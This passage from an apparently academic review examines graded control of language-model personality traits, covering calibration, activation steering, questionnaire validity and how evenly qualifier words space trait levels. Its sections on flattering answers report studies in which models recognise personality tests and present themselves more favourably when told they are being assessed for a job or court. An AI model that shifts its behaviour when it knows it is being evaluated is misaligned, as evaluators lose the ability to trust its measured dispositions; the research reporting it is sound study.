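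Calibration doesn't require working inside the model. It needs only a number that a program can vary and a score that tends to rise with it. The numbers that Cho and Cheong wrote into prompts would meet this requirement for many traits. The worst problem with those prompts was large errors despite high correlations, and calibration could correct those errors wherever a narrow or shifted range caused them. Jin and colleagues did not include a calibrated prompt in their comparisons. That test would be easy to run, and a good result would weaken the case for working inside the model. An internal setting would still offer finer steps, since a model may treat "61 out of 100" and "62 out of 100" alike.

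### When the scale goes out of date

A calibration curve applies to only one trait, one model and one version of the controller. When Jin and colleagues trained their Qwen controller for longer, the flow time needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They did not test the old settings on the new controller, but it scored 81 at a flow time of 1.18. At 1.49 it would probably have scored above 80, so a user who asked for moderate sycophancy would have got an extreme level.

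Remeasuring the three central traits took 1,170 replies. That is manageable for a researcher studying a few traits, but less so for a company that updates its model every month and sells dozens of characters. The curve also depends on the judge's 0–100 ratings, which may not have equal steps themselves.

Averages also hide what individual users get. For one question about smartphones and boredom, the further-trained Llama controller gave replies that scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3 when the requested levels were 20, 40, 60 and 80. The score jumped between 20 and 40, then barely changed. The researchers picked their examples for readability, so this one can't show how common the pattern is. But an average of 40 could come from replies that are all moderately sycophantic or from a mixture of very sycophantic and neutral ones, like the mixtures Yeh and colleagues found. Publishing the spread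 of scores at each setting would show which. The difference may not matter much for a simulated population, but it matters a great deal to a single user who asked for a little warmth.

### Correcting each reply as the model writes it

One way to deal with individual replies is to check the level during writing. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, train a small network to look at the model's activations partway through a reply and predict the score that the finished reply will get. If the prediction $V(h)$ differs from the target $\tau$, the program adjusts the activations before the model writes the next token:

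$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \nabla_h \left(V(h) - \tau\right)^2$$

The symbol $\nabla_h$ stands for the direction in which the squared error grows fastest, so the formula moves the activations the opposite way. Suppose the activation is a single number, $V(h) = 0.5h$, the step size $\alpha$ is 1 and the target is 0.8. An activation of 1.2 gives a prediction of 0.6. The formula raises the activation to 1.4, which gives 0.7, and then to 1.5, which gives 0.75. Each correction halves the gap between the prediction and the target. If the prediction were too high, the same formula would lower it.

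Here $\alpha$ is only a step size, and the user doesn't need to know what it means. Calibrated steering sets the strength in advance from past measurements, while this method is closer to a thermostat, which adjusts in response to the current reading.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on five qualities of a reply, such as helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, rather than on personality. They controlled all five at once, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Among replies that missed the target without any control, 6.6% to 30.7% hit all five values exactly with the method, depending on the model and the task. When the target values were put in the prompt instead, 2.2% to 9.5% did.

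Those percentages look low because a reply must get all five qualities right to count. If the qualities were independent, 30.7% would mean getting each one right about 79% of the time, and 6.6% would mean about 58%. On general dialogue, a small Llama model's five errors added up to an average of 2.19 points without control and 2.16 with it, so the method produced more exact matches but barely reduced the average error. It did better on code, where it cut the total from 2.95 to 1.95 in the best case.

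Personality would be harder in one respect. The predictor learns from a separate model that scores finished replies. Zhang and colleagues could use an existing scorer for helpfulness and the other attributes, but for extraversion someone would first have to build one that rates single replies reliably. A few sentences about a train timetable, for example, may show very little extraversion.

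## The view that questionnaire scores do not measure a stable trait

Sceptics accept that a prompt or a steering vector can move a questionnaire score, but they doubt that the score describes anything beyond the model's answers to that questionnaire on that occasion. If they are right, a control with a hundred levels is no better than one with two, because the extra levels only give finer control over an artefact.

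Some researchers argue that questionnaire scores do not measure a stable trait in language models. They say that the scores change with trivial details of the prompt, that models give flattering answers when they recognise a personality test, that the tests are in the training data, and that the answers don't predict what the models do.

### Trivial changes to the question

In the best-known demonstration, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 a 300-item IPIP personality inventory with three prompts that other research teams had used for such tests. One prompt labels the possible answers with letters, one labels them with numbers, and one only asks for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The researchers then repeated the test with the order of the options or the direction of the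 scale reversed. Reversing the options changed ChatGPT's results, although it does not change people's.

| Prompt | Extraversion | Extraversion, reversed | Neuroticism | Neuroticism, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 | 4.02 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 | 3.72 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Number only | 2.47 | 3.60 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

One study made 30 comparisons between versions of the test for each model. The difference in scores was statistically significant in 29 comparisons for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models. Self-assessment questions have no correct answers, so researchers have no basis for trusting one version's scores over another's.

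The table also suggests a problem with the scoring. ChatGPT's neuroticism is almost as high as its extraversion under every prompt, although chatbots usually score low on neuroticism. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, averaged 1.96 in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. In one version of the test, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. If the calm statements were reverse-scored, it must have mildly agreed with every anxious statement and mildly disagreed with every calm one. More likely, it gave the same answer to every item and nobody reversed the scores for the calm ones.

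If so, the scores measure how readily the models agree, and correct scoring would have brought many of them closer to 3. The differences between prompts would then be smaller, but this would hardly support the use of questionnaires, since a model that gives every item the same answer isn't responding to the items' content. Song and colleagues had already found this in models without instruction tuning. GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very accurate" for 98.9% of the statements they gave it.

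Models have improved a lot since then, so newer tests are more informative. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of wording with the effect of the persona. They used five personas and wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer labels, which gave 3,125 prompts per item. They ran the prompts on 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

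On the Big Five Inventory, two equivalent prompts gave answers that differed by 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. For many items, the choice between equivalent prompts explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did. Changing the instruction or the answer labels usually affected answers more than rewording the persona or the item. Larger models responded more to the persona, but even at 14 billion parameters, the choice of prompt still explained more of the variation for some items.

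The personas may exaggerate the problem. They came from a general collection of character descriptions, which Schwager and colleagues concede may contain little information about the Big Five. An instruction to be "extremely silent" would probably affect extraversion items much more.

Option order also seems to matter less in recent large models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes tested on models including Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, reversed the options and found an average change of only 0.03 points. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and attitudes aren't personality traits, but I would no longer treat option order as a strong argument against testing the best models.

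### Flattering answers

People often make themselves look a little better than they are on personality tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in every model they tested. They gave each model a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch.

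When GPT-4 was given 20 questions at a time instead of one, its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The other three traits also moved in the socially desirable direction. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the top 12%.

Salecha and colleagues think the models recognise the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Another explanation could be that a larger batch lets the model keep its answers consistent with its earlier ones. But when GPT-4 was given only one question and told that it was taking a Big Five survey, its scores shifted about as much as when it was given five questions together.

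Two further checks make other explanations less likely. Paraphrasing the items left the bias about as large, so it doesn't depend on memorised wording. Rewriting every item to mean the opposite reduced the shift to 0.54 standard deviations, whereas it would have reversed the shift if the models had simply been agreeing with everything.

The nine-level experiments presented each item separately, which avoids most of this effect. Pasting a whole inventory into one prompt will probably produce different scores for the same persona, and the difference could easily be larger than the gap between two requested levels.

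Newer models' scores also change with how a test is presented. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) told seven models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, that they were being assessed for a job or for a court. Most scored lower on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy than when they were told that their answers were private. The job scenario had a larger effect than the court scenario.

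A flattering score can still be accurate. In the cooperation study, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Its developers presumably trained it to be careful and calm, so these scores may be partly accurate. The shifts in scores between test conditions are better evidence of bias, because the model stays the same.

### Questionnaires in the training data

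The standard inventories are freely available online, so models' training data probably includes them, along with their scoring rules and many papers about the results. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four inventories, which cover personality, values, moral views and dark traits. The table shows some of the results for the 44-item Big Five Inventory.

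| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 84% | 67% | 36% | 19% | – |
| Match items to traits (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Error in scoring the answers (points) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Error in hitting a target score (points) | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 1.73 |

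The keyword test is the best evidence of memorisation. Many different adjectives would fit "I see myself as someone who is ...", so a model that supplies the original one 84% of the time was almost certainly trained on the questionnaire.

The other tests mostly require comprehension. In the last one, the model is given an item, its trait, the answer options and a target score of 1, 3 or 5 points, and must choose the answer that earns it. Anyone who understands the word "talkative" can do this without having seen the inventory. A comparison with newly written items would distinguish memory from comprehension, but the study didn't include one.

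The distinction hardly matters to a sceptic. GPT-5 matched every target score exactly, with no persona in the prompt. By the definitions used here, that is perfectly calibrated control of a questionnaire score, but it does not show how the model would write or act. A model told to be extremely extraverted could choose its answers in the same way, even if the items were paraphrased.

### What models report and what they do

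If a questionnaire measures a trait, its scores should help to predict behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this in 12 instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them.
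- Implicit bias: it pairs names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: it answers factual questions and gives its confidence twice. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy, and another compares the two confidence ratings.
- Sycophancy: it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

Research on people predicts how traits should relate to these tasks. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. Only about 24% of the associations in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the expected direction, about what chance would produce. Only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

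The next experiment is more directly relevant to graded control. The researchers used three published styles of trait prompt to give the models an agreeable persona, then tested whether self-reports or behaviour predicted the persona's presence. In the result they highlight, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt contained the persona by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. One prompt style had a significant but small effect on sycophancy. A persona with high self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire scores without reliably changing risk-taking.

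The persona result is stronger than the association result. Within a single model, self-reports varied only because of random sampling, temperature (which sets how random the sampling is) and three generic system prompts. The associations therefore depended largely on whether small fluctuations in the answers went with small fluctuations in behaviour. Even among people, who differ far more, the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. The persona prompts, by contrast, changed the self-reports a great deal, so there was plenty of variation for behaviour to follow.

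Most of the same team addressed the weak human correlations in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, excluding implicit bias, which is within the usual human range. The most strongly correlated Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

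Much of this agreement arose because the models could see their earlier answers. When the task moved to a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, though for honesty only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all tasks, two of the 11 models kept a clear positive link. Adding persona descriptions made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the link in any of the other nine.

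Human questionnaires may ask models about the wrong things, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The items formed five internally consistent scales, but scores on them had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies. The behaviour itself was measurable, since human raters and model judges agreed with each other at 0.51.

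One of Contreras's results suggests that a model judge may be a poor check on questionnaire scores. On a scale for how helpfully a model adapts to the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The self-reports and the judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that people don't share. The finding rests on 25 models and one barely significant statistical test, so it needs to be replicated.

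Models may have stable tendencies even if questionnaires do not measure them. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour in concrete scenarios, yet the behaviour was reproducible. A model's profile did change somewhat between making its own decisions, giving advice and carrying out instructions. The evidence against questionnaires is much stronger than the evidence against the idea that a model has a characteristic way of behaving.

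### What a claim about a model's psychology requires

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) brings these objections together in a "dual-validity framework". It combines psychometric standards, which concern what a score means, with causal standards, which concern whether an experiment shows that one thing caused another. Psychologists usually apply the two separately, but research on models needs both because the same output often serves as a measurement and as the result of an experiment. If a change in punctuation can alter the answer "I am anxious", the answer is a poor measure of anxiety and poor evidence that an upsetting prompt made the model anxious.

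The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Each row of the table adds to the requirements of the rows above it.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The model can tell which essays extraverts wrote | Accuracy against known answers, whatever the wording of the prompt |
| Behavioural characterisation | The model is extraverted | Evidence that the score reflects extraversion, from properly controlled tests |
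| Human simulation | Extraverts would answer this survey as the model does | A match with human data that survives changes of format |
| Cognitive modelling | The model shows how extraversion works in people | Evidence that its internal processes resemble human ones |

The hardest part is showing that a score reflects a trait. Lin draws on a theory that a test is valid only if the trait exists in the test-taker and changes in the trait cause changes in the score. Research on people can't establish this for a model, and consistent results can't either. A clinical thermometer in boiling water also gives the same reading every time, because it is stuck at its maximum. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical pattern that researchers mistake for a psychological trait.

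When one model simulates a thousand respondents, treating its replies as if they came from independent participants makes the results look more certain than they are. Serapio-García and colleagues used personas to create the population for their statistics. Gupta and colleagues made a similar criticism of this approach, comparing it to asking one person to take the same test many times while pretending to be different people.

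Lin wants psychologists to keep studying models, but suggests defining new traits that suit them. Conscientiousness, for example, might mean keeping a reply well organised and its format consistent. He also warns that a prompt that specifies the task in too much detail may measure how well a model follows instructions instead of any tendency of its own. Someone building a controllable persona, though, wants the model to follow instructions.

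### What a controlled persona needs

Supporters of graded control can reply to the sceptics that a model doesn't need a stable trait of its own to express one through a persona, just as a novelist doesn't have to be shy to write a shy character. Controlling the persona requires only a dependable link between the requested trait level and the output. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes a similar division, in which the model is a simulator and stable dispositions belong to the personas it adopts. It adds that many characters a model can play may be too unstable to count as personas.

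I think this reply refutes the claim that control is meaningless without an inner trait. It also makes the causal half of Lin's framework easier to satisfy, because an experimenter can set the level and see what changes. But some version of each of the four arguments still holds.

Sensitivity to wording limits how precisely a trait can be measured and controlled. GPT-4o's extraversion score ranged over 3.88 points across nine levels, or about half a point per step. In the small models that Schwager and colleagues tested, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the answer to a single item by at least half a point on average. Averaging over 60 items would cancel some of these changes, but not the effect of a new instruction that shifts every answer in the same direction. Distinguishing fine levels therefore requires fixed wording, and a calibration curve measured with one prompt may be wrong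 for another.

Flattering answers bias questionnaire scores, but better questionnaires can reduce this bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models 50 personas with known Big Five levels. The personas were described with the adjectives and qualifiers of the nine-level prompts. The models answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores differed greatly between the two conditions.

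The researchers then put 60 statements into 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair measure different traits but are equally flattering, and the model says which one describes it better and by how much. The model can no longer make a good impression by choosing the more flattering statement, and the shift in scores became much smaller. The scores still largely matched the intended profiles, so the requested trait levels were present and measurable. However, telling a model to make a good impression is an extreme test, because an obedient model should follow that instruction.

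Contamination weakens the evidence for control more than the control itself. When the only evidence is a questionnaire, a method may have taught the model only which answers to choose. This problem affects many of the results for adjective prompts, and especially *FATE-5* and *Fusian*, which used questionnaire answers in training. Ratings of free text are much less vulnerable to it, and there is some evidence that a model's questionnaire scores after shaping do predict how it writes.

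The reply only partly answers the argument from behaviour. Someone who sets a persona does not need the unprompted model's self-report to predict its choices. But the reply does depend on persona prompts changing behaviour as well as self-reports, and *The Personality Illusion* found that they barely changed behaviour. This matters a great deal for a simulated player in an economic game, though little for a chatbot that only has to sound cheerful. The evidence is still thin, since the paper tested only two personas, each on one task and without intermediate levels.

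Behaviour may change so little partly because the model's default action often suits the assigned character already. In the simulated role-play stories of *ANIMASK* (2026), this was true of about three choices out of four, and the persona changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. Where the default action did not suit the character, it was more cautious than the character would be, so a model asked to play a reckless gambler may talk recklessly but still bet carefully.

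## Whether described levels are equally spaced

Someone who changes a character from "a bit talkative" to "talkative", and then to "very talkative", may expect two equal changes. Uneven steps matter more to a researcher who builds a simulated population from described levels than to a user adjusting an assistant.

"Equally spaced" can mean equal steps in questionnaire points or equal steps in the trait. Anyone with the scores can check the spacing in points, but the spacing in the trait is much harder to check. A result about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

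### What a high correlation leaves open

Suppose a model fills in an extraversion inventory at all nine levels of the adjective prompts and gets these invented median scores.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Step from the level below | – | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

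The rank correlation is exactly 1 because the score rises with each level. The linear correlation is 0.99, yet the score rises nine times as much from "silent" to "a bit silent" as from "very talkative" to "extremely talkative".

The linear correlation is high because it compares the scores' distances from a straight line with their total spread, which is large when nine levels cover most of the scale. The best-fitting line differs from the scores by about 0.2 points on average and by 0.3 at most. These differences are small compared with the range of 3.6 points but large compared with the average step of 0.45. The line also predicts a score slightly above the scale's maximum of 5 at level 9.

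A high rank correlation doesn't even show that a model distinguishes all nine levels. A model that scored "very" the same as "extremely", and "a bit talkative" the same as "talkative", would produce only five different scores. Its rank correlation would still be 0.98, equal to GPT-4o's best result in the nine-level study. GPT-4o's scores also vary between biographies, which lowers the correlation, so it probably merges fewer levels than this. But we can't tell from the correlation alone which levels, if any, it merges.

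Serapio-García and colleagues chose rank correlation because they regarded their levels as ordinal, and they never claimed that the levels were equally spaced. They did claim "granularity of up to nine levels", but the paper gives median scores as numbers only for levels 1 and 9. For the levels in between, readers have to rely on plots, which show the distribution of scores for one version of Flan-PaLM moving upwards from each level to the next. The eight step sizes don't seem to have been published, but anyone could quickly calculate them from the test scores, which are in a public archive.

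Cho and Cheong described their numerical prompts as giving "proportional control". Their evidence was the linear correlation between ten requested values and the resulting scores. They apparently recorded only one score per value, with fairly random sampling, so a reader can't tell uneven spacing from random variation.

### How people space the same words

If a model has learned what "very" and "extremely" mean from people, it should space them as people do. The psychologist Norman Cliff spent several years trying to find out how that is. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, looked for a "law of word mixture" that would predict the strength of a phrase from its parts. The theory he published in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959) is that the adverb multiplies the adjective:

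$$x_{ij} = c_i s_j + K$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the rating of the whole phrase, $s_j$ is the adjective's distance from neutral, $c_i$ is the adverb's multiplier, and $K$ is the neutral rating. If $K = 3$, $s_j = 1.2$ for "talkative", and $c_i = 1.25$ for "very", then "very talkative" should be rated $1.25 \times 1.2 + 3 = 4.5$.

The nine levels consist of a neutral point and four strengths on each side, so they are equally spaced if and only if the strengths lie one, two, three and four equal steps from neutral. An adjective without an adverb is the second strength, so "a bit" must multiply its distance from neutral by 0.5, "very" by 1.5, and "extremely" by 2.

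Human ratings don't meet the condition. In *Ordering adverbs by their scaling effect on adjective intensity*, Ruppenhofer, Brandes and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate phrases on a slider from −100 to 100. The phrases combined 14 adverbs with 16 adjectives, such as "smart", "dumb" and "warm", and each received about 20 ratings. The researchers ignored the sign and averaged over the adjectives. They didn't test "a bit", so the table uses "a little".

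| Qualifier | Average strength | Implied multiplier | Multiplier for equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 26.7 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| none | 62.7 | 1 | 1 |
| very | 78.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| extremely | 91.1 | 1.45 | 2 |

On a scale from 1 to 5 with "neither" at 3, these strengths put the nine levels at 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.3, 4.6 and 4.8. These values are close to the invented scores from the first example, and their linear correlation with the level is also 0.99. So a model that used the qualifiers just as these raters did would have uneven levels, with the largest step nearly three times the smallest. Perfectly even levels would suggest that the model uses the qualifiers differently from ordinary English.

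The slider may have caused some of the unevenness. Participants rated each adjective on its own before they rated it with adverbs, and the average rating without an adverb was 62.7. An adjective with "extremely" would have needed a rating of about 125 to be twice as strong as the adjective alone, but the slider stopped at 100.

Multiplication may not be quite the right rule either. In 1955, Cliff planned to use the law to decide which words belonged to the class it described, so words that broke it would not have counted as evidence against it. Later experiments found that intensifiers do not simply multiply when the same person rates several phrases. When different people rate different phrases, the intensifier often makes little difference. *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups* (Cliff, 1960) extended the work to English and French, but concluded only that this kind of analysis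 "may have some utility" for comparing languages.

The effect of a degree word also depends on the adjective it modifies. The linguists Kennedy and McNally argue that it depends on whether the adjective's scale has an end and whether the standard for using the adjective shifts with context. The scale for "silent" ends at saying nothing, while "talkative" has no upper limit. This may be why "a bit talkative" sounds normal and "a bit silent" sounds odd. The nine-level prompts use the same qualifiers for every adjective, so the steps between levels are probably not equal for all of them.

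A small medical survey found uneven steps in words that patients choose from on a real questionnaire. Navarro, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Differences in Interpretation of Words Essential in Medical Expert-Patient Communication*, studied a form on which people who have had surgery for sarcoma, a type of cancer, say how hard they find everyday tasks. They asked 12 patients, 12 physiotherapists and 12 surgeons to draw an ellipse on a line to show the range that each answer covers. The patients' results were:

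| Answer | Centre | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible to do | 0.69 | – |
| Extremely difficult | 1.71 | 1.03 |
| Moderately difficult | 4.36 | 2.65 |
| A little bit difficult | 6.43 | 2.08 |
| Not at all difficult | 9.05 | 2.62 |

All three groups put the answers in the same order, but none spaced them evenly. Scoring the answers as equally spaced therefore overstates a patient's progress from "impossible" to "extremely difficult" relative to the later steps. Navarro and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. Their method also shifts the answers at the two ends slightly inward, because an ellipse at the end of a line has its centre inside the line.

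People agreed least on the phrase "a little bit difficult". The ranges they drew for it covered most of the line, and the physiotherapists seemed to split into two groups that read it differently. This is a problem for the nine-level prompts, which use "a bit" for the two levels next to the midpoint, where most real people would be.

### Finding evenly spaced words for a model

*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, by Shang Zhou, Feng Yao and colleagues, was the first serious attempt to measure the spacing of described levels in language models. It covers anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness at ten levels each, and predates most work on graded personality.

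They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other four attributes, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of sentences and say which showed more of the attribute, then converted the results into ratings with the Elo system from chess. A sentence with a 100-point lead wins 64% of comparisons, wherever the two sentences are on the scale. For anger, "Let's work on this issue together" was rated around 860 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" around 2,134. Human raters chose the higher-rated sentence about as often as the Elo formula predicts.

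Zhou and colleagues then drew a straight line from the lowest target rating to the highest and measured how far each level's average was from it. Unlike a correlation, this measure directly penalises uneven steps. It also penalises a range that is too narrow, so a large error doesn't always mean uneven spacing.

They tried three sets of phrases. To tailor the first set to each model, they tested 20 candidate phrases for each attribute and picked the ten with the best combined result for closeness to the line, consistency across questions and relevance of the replies. They chose the second set in the same way but used the other models' results. The third was a fixed list for every attribute, running from "extremely not" to "a little bit not" and from "a little bit" to "extremely". The table shows the errors for GPT-4, apparently measured in levels.

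| Attribute | Tailored phrases | Phrases chosen for other models | Fixed qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

The fixed qualifiers resemble the nine-level prompts, and they usually missed by more than one level. The awkward wording probably caused some of this error. People rarely write "extremely not angry", and an opposite such as "calm" might have worked better.

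Tailoring phrases to a model is a form of calibration, with words in place of a numerical setting. It gave good results but, like other calibrations, didn't transfer well between models. For the same level of formality, "highly inappropriate" worked best for GPT-4 and a neutral description worked best for Llama 2 70B. Sometimes even the order of the best phrases differed between models, although picking the best ten of 20 from noisy results would produce some disagreement by itself.

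Zhou and colleagues could compare tailored phrases with adding a direction to the model's activations in 15 cases. The phrases spaced the levels more evenly in 12 of them, although the strengths of the added direction had been tuned in the same way. The models were from 2022 and 2023, and no one has properly repeated the study on newer ones.

### Ten words and five outputs

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Daniel Tabach, May 2026) avoids the problem of rating text by having the model choose a number. Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled how a group of workers divided its time between three tasks. It was told "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation", with only the word changing between trials, and replied by setting a percentage.

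He used ten words, listed here from weakest to strongest expected effect: "slightly" and "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", "moderately", "considerably" and "substantially", "significantly", and finally "drastically" and "dramatically". He ran each word 30 times at temperature 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible.

The ten words gave only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% in every run, while "moderately" gave only 45%. The stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both giving 70%. The rank correlation between expected strength and output was 0.845, which many papers would report as strong control.

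Tabach suggests the model may have understood "moderately" as an instruction to keep things moderate. He also thinks 50% could be a hedge, since it is the least committal number. An instruction with no adverb ("spend more time on innovation") would have tested this. If it also produced 50%, the four weak words would have had no effect.

In a second experiment, the prompt stated the current percentage and asked the model to increase it by an amount described with one of the same ten words. The effect of each word depended heavily on the starting percentage.

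| Starting share | Effect of the words |
|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | Strong words ended about 40 percentage points above weak ones |
| 50% | The gap was 5 points |
| 75% | All ten words gave 80% |
| 89% | Weak words gave a small increase, and most strong words gave no change |

For starting shares up to 25%, the choice of word accounted for 65% of the variation in the ranked outputs and the starting share for 13%. For starting shares from 32% to 75%, the word accounted for 7% and the starting share for 88%.

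At 89%, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs, usually with an explanation that the shares must add up to 100%. "Dramatically" produced a change only once. But "drastically", which had matched "dramatically" in the first experiment, nearly always raised the share, to a median of 91%. Perhaps the model interpreted "drastically" as "as much as possible", an instruction it can always follow.

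Raising the temperature to 0.7 made the outputs more varied but didn't separate the weak words. When the prompt gave a percentage, the model set exactly that percentage, so it could use the tool correctly.

The ten words produced only five distinct medians, but Tabach had sorted them into six groups of similar strength and expected some to give similar results. The more serious failures are that "slightly" and "somewhat" had the same median and that "moderately" had a lower one. He also chose the order himself, drawing on a standard grammar of English whose lists include only three of the ten words. He has not yet asked people to do the task, and they might well treat "slightly" and "mildly" alike too.

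The study covers one small model and one invented task, dividing up working hours, which is very different from playing a character. It tests only requests for an increase and doesn't include "a bit", "very" or "extremely". The effect of the starting point may not apply to the nine-level prompts, because they describe what a person is like and don't ask for a change. It is much more relevant when a user tells an assistant to be "slightly more talkative", since the result may depend on how talkative the assistant already is.

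### What happens at the ends of the scale

Even a model that changed a character's trait in equal steps would produce uneven questionnaire scores. A character who already answers "very accurate" to "Am the life of the party" can't give a higher answer when the prompt asks for more extraversion. As the trait gets stronger, more items reach their maximum, so each step adds less to the score. This is called a ceiling effect, and the same effect at the bottom of the scale is called a floor effect.

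A common way to describe the squeeze is a logistic curve. If $\theta$ is the strength of the trait, with 0 in the middle, the score is

$$y = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 increases the score from 3.00 to 3.92. Raising it from 3 to 4 is an equally large change in the trait, but increases the score only from 4.81 to 4.93.

The formula also works in reverse, as $\theta = \ln\frac{y-1}{5-y}$. Here are the steps from the first example before and after this correction.

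| Between levels | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In questionnaire points | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the correction | 1.15 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The step from level 1 to level 2 was one of the smallest and is now one of the two largest. The linear correlation with the level is 0.99 in both rows. The scores alone don't show which row is more accurate, because the logistic curve is an assumption and other curves would give different step sizes.

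Real scores get close enough to the ends of the scale for this to matter. GPT-4o's median extraversion score at level 1 was 1.02. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the median conscientiousness score at level 9 was 5.00, so at least half of the 50 simulated people gave the highest-scoring answer to every conscientiousness item. A prompt could ask for an even more conscientious person, but those scores could not go any higher. Items that only a very extreme person would agree with might separate the top levels, but ordinary inventories have few of them because they are rarely needed to measure ordinary people.

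Model judges have the same problem on a longer scale. When Feng and colleagues steered a model towards calmness, the judge's score began at 96 out of 100 and stayed there, so their results can't show whether the model became any calmer.

A judge may also reach the end of its scale sooner than a person would. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a language model rated sentences containing "even" or "only". People rated the "only" sentences 4.31 on average, while the model always rated them 5.00. For "even", people averaged 2.07 and the model 1.41. The task did not involve personality, but a judge that rated characters this way would exaggerate the difference between low and high levels and erase differences among the high ones.

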